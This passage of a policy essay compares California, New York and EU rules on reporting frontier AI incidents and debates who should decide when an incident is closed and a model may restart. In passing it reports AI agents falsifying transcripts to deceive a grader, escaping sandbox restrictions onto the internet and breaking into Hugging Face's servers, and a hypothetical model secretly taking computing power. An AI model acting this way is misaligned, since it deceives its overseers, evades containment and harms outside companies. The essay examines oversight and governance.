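
The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

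The list leaves out many serious incidents. A developer doesn't have to report stolen weights until the theft has hurt someone. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) criticises rules that wait for confirmed harm, because a developer can see that its weights were stolen but often can't see what happens to them next. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI's agents did falsify transcripts to deceive a grader, so the fourth category might have applied, but OpenAI could have argued that these small experiments did not demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe.

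A report has to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A lab could provide all of this without stating whether the activity had stopped. If the lab later learns more, it may amend the report but doesn't have to. LastPass, Okta and Barracuda took between 16 and 76 days to correct their first accounts, and under a rule like California's they would not have had to report those corrections to the state.

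SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. This could cover a careless all-clear for a grave incident, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest all-clear based on an unfinished search would often be exempt.

A large developer could set its own rule for when an incident can be closed. California requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they respond to critical safety incidents. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), points out that the commitments in this framework are legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a lab wrote into its framework that it would close an incident only after an outside retest, California could fine it for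 skipping the retest. But the threat of fines also gives labs a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will learn little from them. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists January 1, 2027 as the due date for the office's first annual summary, which will contain only anonymised and combined information.

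### New York: a shorter deadline and room for new rules

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers the same four kinds of incident and requires the same four pieces of information. Amending a report is optional, as it is in California.

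The main difference is the deadline, which requires a developer to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A lab therefore can't delay its report by prolonging the investigation. But a report made within 72 hours can rarely support a claim that the incident is contained. For example, OpenAI opened its incident on July 5, 2026, and three days later its agents were back on the internet without OpenAI knowing.

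New York has also set up an office within its financial regulator to write rules under the act. The act lists "post-critical safety incident information" among the extra reporting requirements that the office may consider. The office could therefore ask for a closing report without a new law, though this would not by itself allow it to reject the lab's conclusion.

### The EU: an incident is resolved once the lab has acted

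The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models. Signing is voluntary, but gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Kodama and Chen name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of its safety and security chapter.

The Code requires labs to send reports to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The first is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and must cover the dates of the incident, the harm, the chain of events and the lab's response, as far as the lab knows them. The lab must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Only the final report has to include an analysis of the root cause, so labs can largely avoid rushing that analysis to meet a deadline.

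| Requirement | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days |
| Updates | Optional | Optional | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved |
| Closing report | None | None yet | Within 60 days of resolution |
| Who decides that the incident is over | Not specified | Not specified | The lab |

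Under the Code, an incident is resolved when the lab has "adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible" and to assess and mitigate related systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The definition doesn't require the measures to have worked, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve anything before the 60 days begin.

If the Code had applied to OpenAI's compromised server, OpenAI could plausibly have called the incident resolved on July 6, after its repairs. Less than two days later, the agents escaped again. The final report would not have been due until September 4. The AI Office might have objected that OpenAI had not assessed the agents' behaviour by July 6, but the Code doesn't specify how thorough an assessment must be.

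A lab has reasons to declare an incident resolved too early or too late. Declaring it early ends the updates due every four weeks. Declaring it late postpones the root-cause analysis, because the 60-day deadline for that analysis starts only when the lab declares the incident resolved.

Some harms have no clear end. Gomez and colleagues cite psychological harm from chatbots, which may affect a small share of a very large number of users for as long as the service runs. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A lab could leave such an incident unresolved indefinitely, or declare it resolved as soon as it adopted a countermeasure. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying financial firms, which track fraud losses and escalate when these exceed a set tolerance. They propose this for deciding when to raise an alarm, but a lab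 could also close an incident only after the rate of harm has stayed below the tolerance for a stated period.

The Code is stricter about stolen weights than California's law is. It requires a lab to report a serious security breach, such as weight theft, within five days, even if the lab thinks it only reasonably likely that its model was involved. But Gomez and colleagues read the AI Act's definition of a serious incident as requiring harm in nearly all cases. The Act's definition prevails over the Code where they conflict, so a lab might argue that it doesn't have to report a theft with no known victims.

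### What evidence the AI Office can ask for

Labs that sign the Code must keep records of each incident for at least five years. They must also be ready to give the AI Office detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, test results and safety measures, and to explain their main decisions about risk. These requirements don't specifically mention raw transcripts or network logs, which are often the best evidence of an incident's scope.

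The Commission also has powers under the AI Act itself. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it was due to start enforcing the rules on August 2, 2026, with measures such as requests for information, access to models and recalls. Access to a model would let the AI Office retest a misaligned behaviour without relying on the lab's results, but it would be much less useful after a suspected weight theft or a misuse campaign, where most of the evidence is in the lab's records.

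### Proposals for approving a restart

O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed in 2023, before any of these rules existed, that developers should have a formal process for authorising a withdrawn model's return. They wanted extensive testing first, ideally with outside auditors, and "an extremely high bar" for any model that had shown it could cause a catastrophe. If no fix was good enough, the lab should consider retiring the model. In one of their invented scenarios, a lab shuts down a model that has been secretly taking computing power from other users, and won't bring back earlier models until it knows whether they could do the same. O'Brien and colleagues did not recommend how a lab should divide authority over such decisions.

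In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its revised response plan would include clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The company did not mention an outside approver or publish criteria for a restart. However, it was restarting in stages, with some research resumed under new controls and its largest planned training run on hold until smaller ones had provided more evidence that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked.

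The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, assumes in its May 2026 brief that the affected developer will lead the response. Outside lawyers, forensic consultants and, in serious cases, government agencies may help. The brief covers containment and recovery but not who should decide that they are complete.

METR has proposed the largest role for outsiders. About a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The Decoder reported that METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

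METR wanted to know, among other things, whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the root causes. A lab needs to know this before it claims to have removed the cause. According to METR's summary, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), the terms of its work at OpenAI excluded this question, as well as how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested publishing the basic facts from a narrower one first. METR has some interest in the outcome because it is one of the few organisations that could do this work. The Decoder describes the proposal as leaving the final decision with the lab.

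### Why labs might keep the decision

The lab knows its systems best and already has access to them. An outsider would need weeks to learn how OpenAI's package server connected to its sandboxes, and the delay could prolong restrictions that no longer protect anyone. Outside investigators would also need access to model weights, customers' data and descriptions of unfixed security flaws, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak.

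Outsiders also can't approve the closure of every incident, because there are far too many. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a system for receiving reports doesn't give an institution the capacity to act on them.

Perhaps the labs' best argument against outside control is that it could make them disclose less. Platformer points out that the law did not require OpenAI to publish so much detail about the Hugging Face attack. If a lab could lose control over when it restarts its research by publishing such an account, the next lab might publish only a paragraph. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that companies share less when they fear penalties or lawsuits. Its members would face those penalties, but the concern is plausible.

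Mandatory reporting reduces this problem because a lab can't legally avoid outside scrutiny by staying silent. Protection from blame can also help. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated under a no-blame principle. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

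### Why an outsider might decide

A lab that judges its own incident benefits from a favourable answer and controls most of the evidence. It chooses which transcripts to search and which dates the investigation covers. The first set of transcripts OpenAI gave METR contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity, apparently by accident, and the investigators found the gap only because they tested for it.

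An outsider can also apply a standard that the affected party would rather avoid. WHO declared the end of Uganda's 2026 Ebola outbreak a month after the country's health ministry did, because WHO counted a patient the ministry had left out.

A lab must be able to stop a dangerous test within minutes, but it rarely has to declare the danger over that quickly. O'Brien and colleagues describe the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. A lab could similarly give many people the power to stop a model and require outside approval only to restart it. If customers such as emergency services can't wait, the lab could restore a limited service first.

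Outsiders have biases too. In the earlier example, the restrictions should have stayed until the risk fell below 1 per cent, but a lab that bore a tenth of the harm would have lifted them at about 9 per cent. A regulator that takes the blame for every failure but bears a tenth of the loss from waiting would keep them until the risk fell to about 0.1 per cent. If each clean week halves the odds that the incident is still live, the lab would lift the restrictions about three weeks too soon and the regulator about three weeks too late.

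### How vaccine trials restart

Drug companies faced a similar conflict of interest in 2020, when AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson each paused a COVID-19 vaccine trial after a participant fell ill. O'Brien and colleagues describe the procedure in a footnote. The company has to report the illness to the regulator and to an independent safety board, and either the company or the board can pause the trial. The board then investigates and recommends restarting the trial, keeping it stopped, or restarting it slowly with more testing. Regulators review the recommendation and can ask for more information. Before AstraZeneca could resume one of its trials, regulators in five countries, including Brazil and the UK, had to agree.

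This deals with several of the labs' objections, although O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it can be cumbersome. The company can still stop at once, and the board can examine confidential data without publishing it. Because the board is in place before anything goes wrong, it doesn't have to negotiate access during a crisis, as METR had to with OpenAI. An AI lab could appoint a similar board with permanent access to its transcripts and network records.

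The comparison works best for misaligned behaviour, because the lab usually wants to restart a model, a set of tests or something similar, and a board can withhold approval. OpenAI's restart on July 7 was such a decision. A board that asked what the agents had been doing on the server might have heard about the message board from the staff who had seen it in May. After a weight leak or a misuse campaign, there may be nothing to restart. A board could still check the lab's statement before publication, but its approval would not recover a copied file or keep a banned operator from returning.

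Boards would have time to review only the most serious incidents, and a lab that rates severity itself can avoid review by giving an incident a low rating. A safer trigger for review would be a fact that is harder to dispute, such as a model running commands on an outside company's server without permission. That trigger would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and some of the cases that Anthropic described in October 2026 as significantly less severe than its four break-ins.
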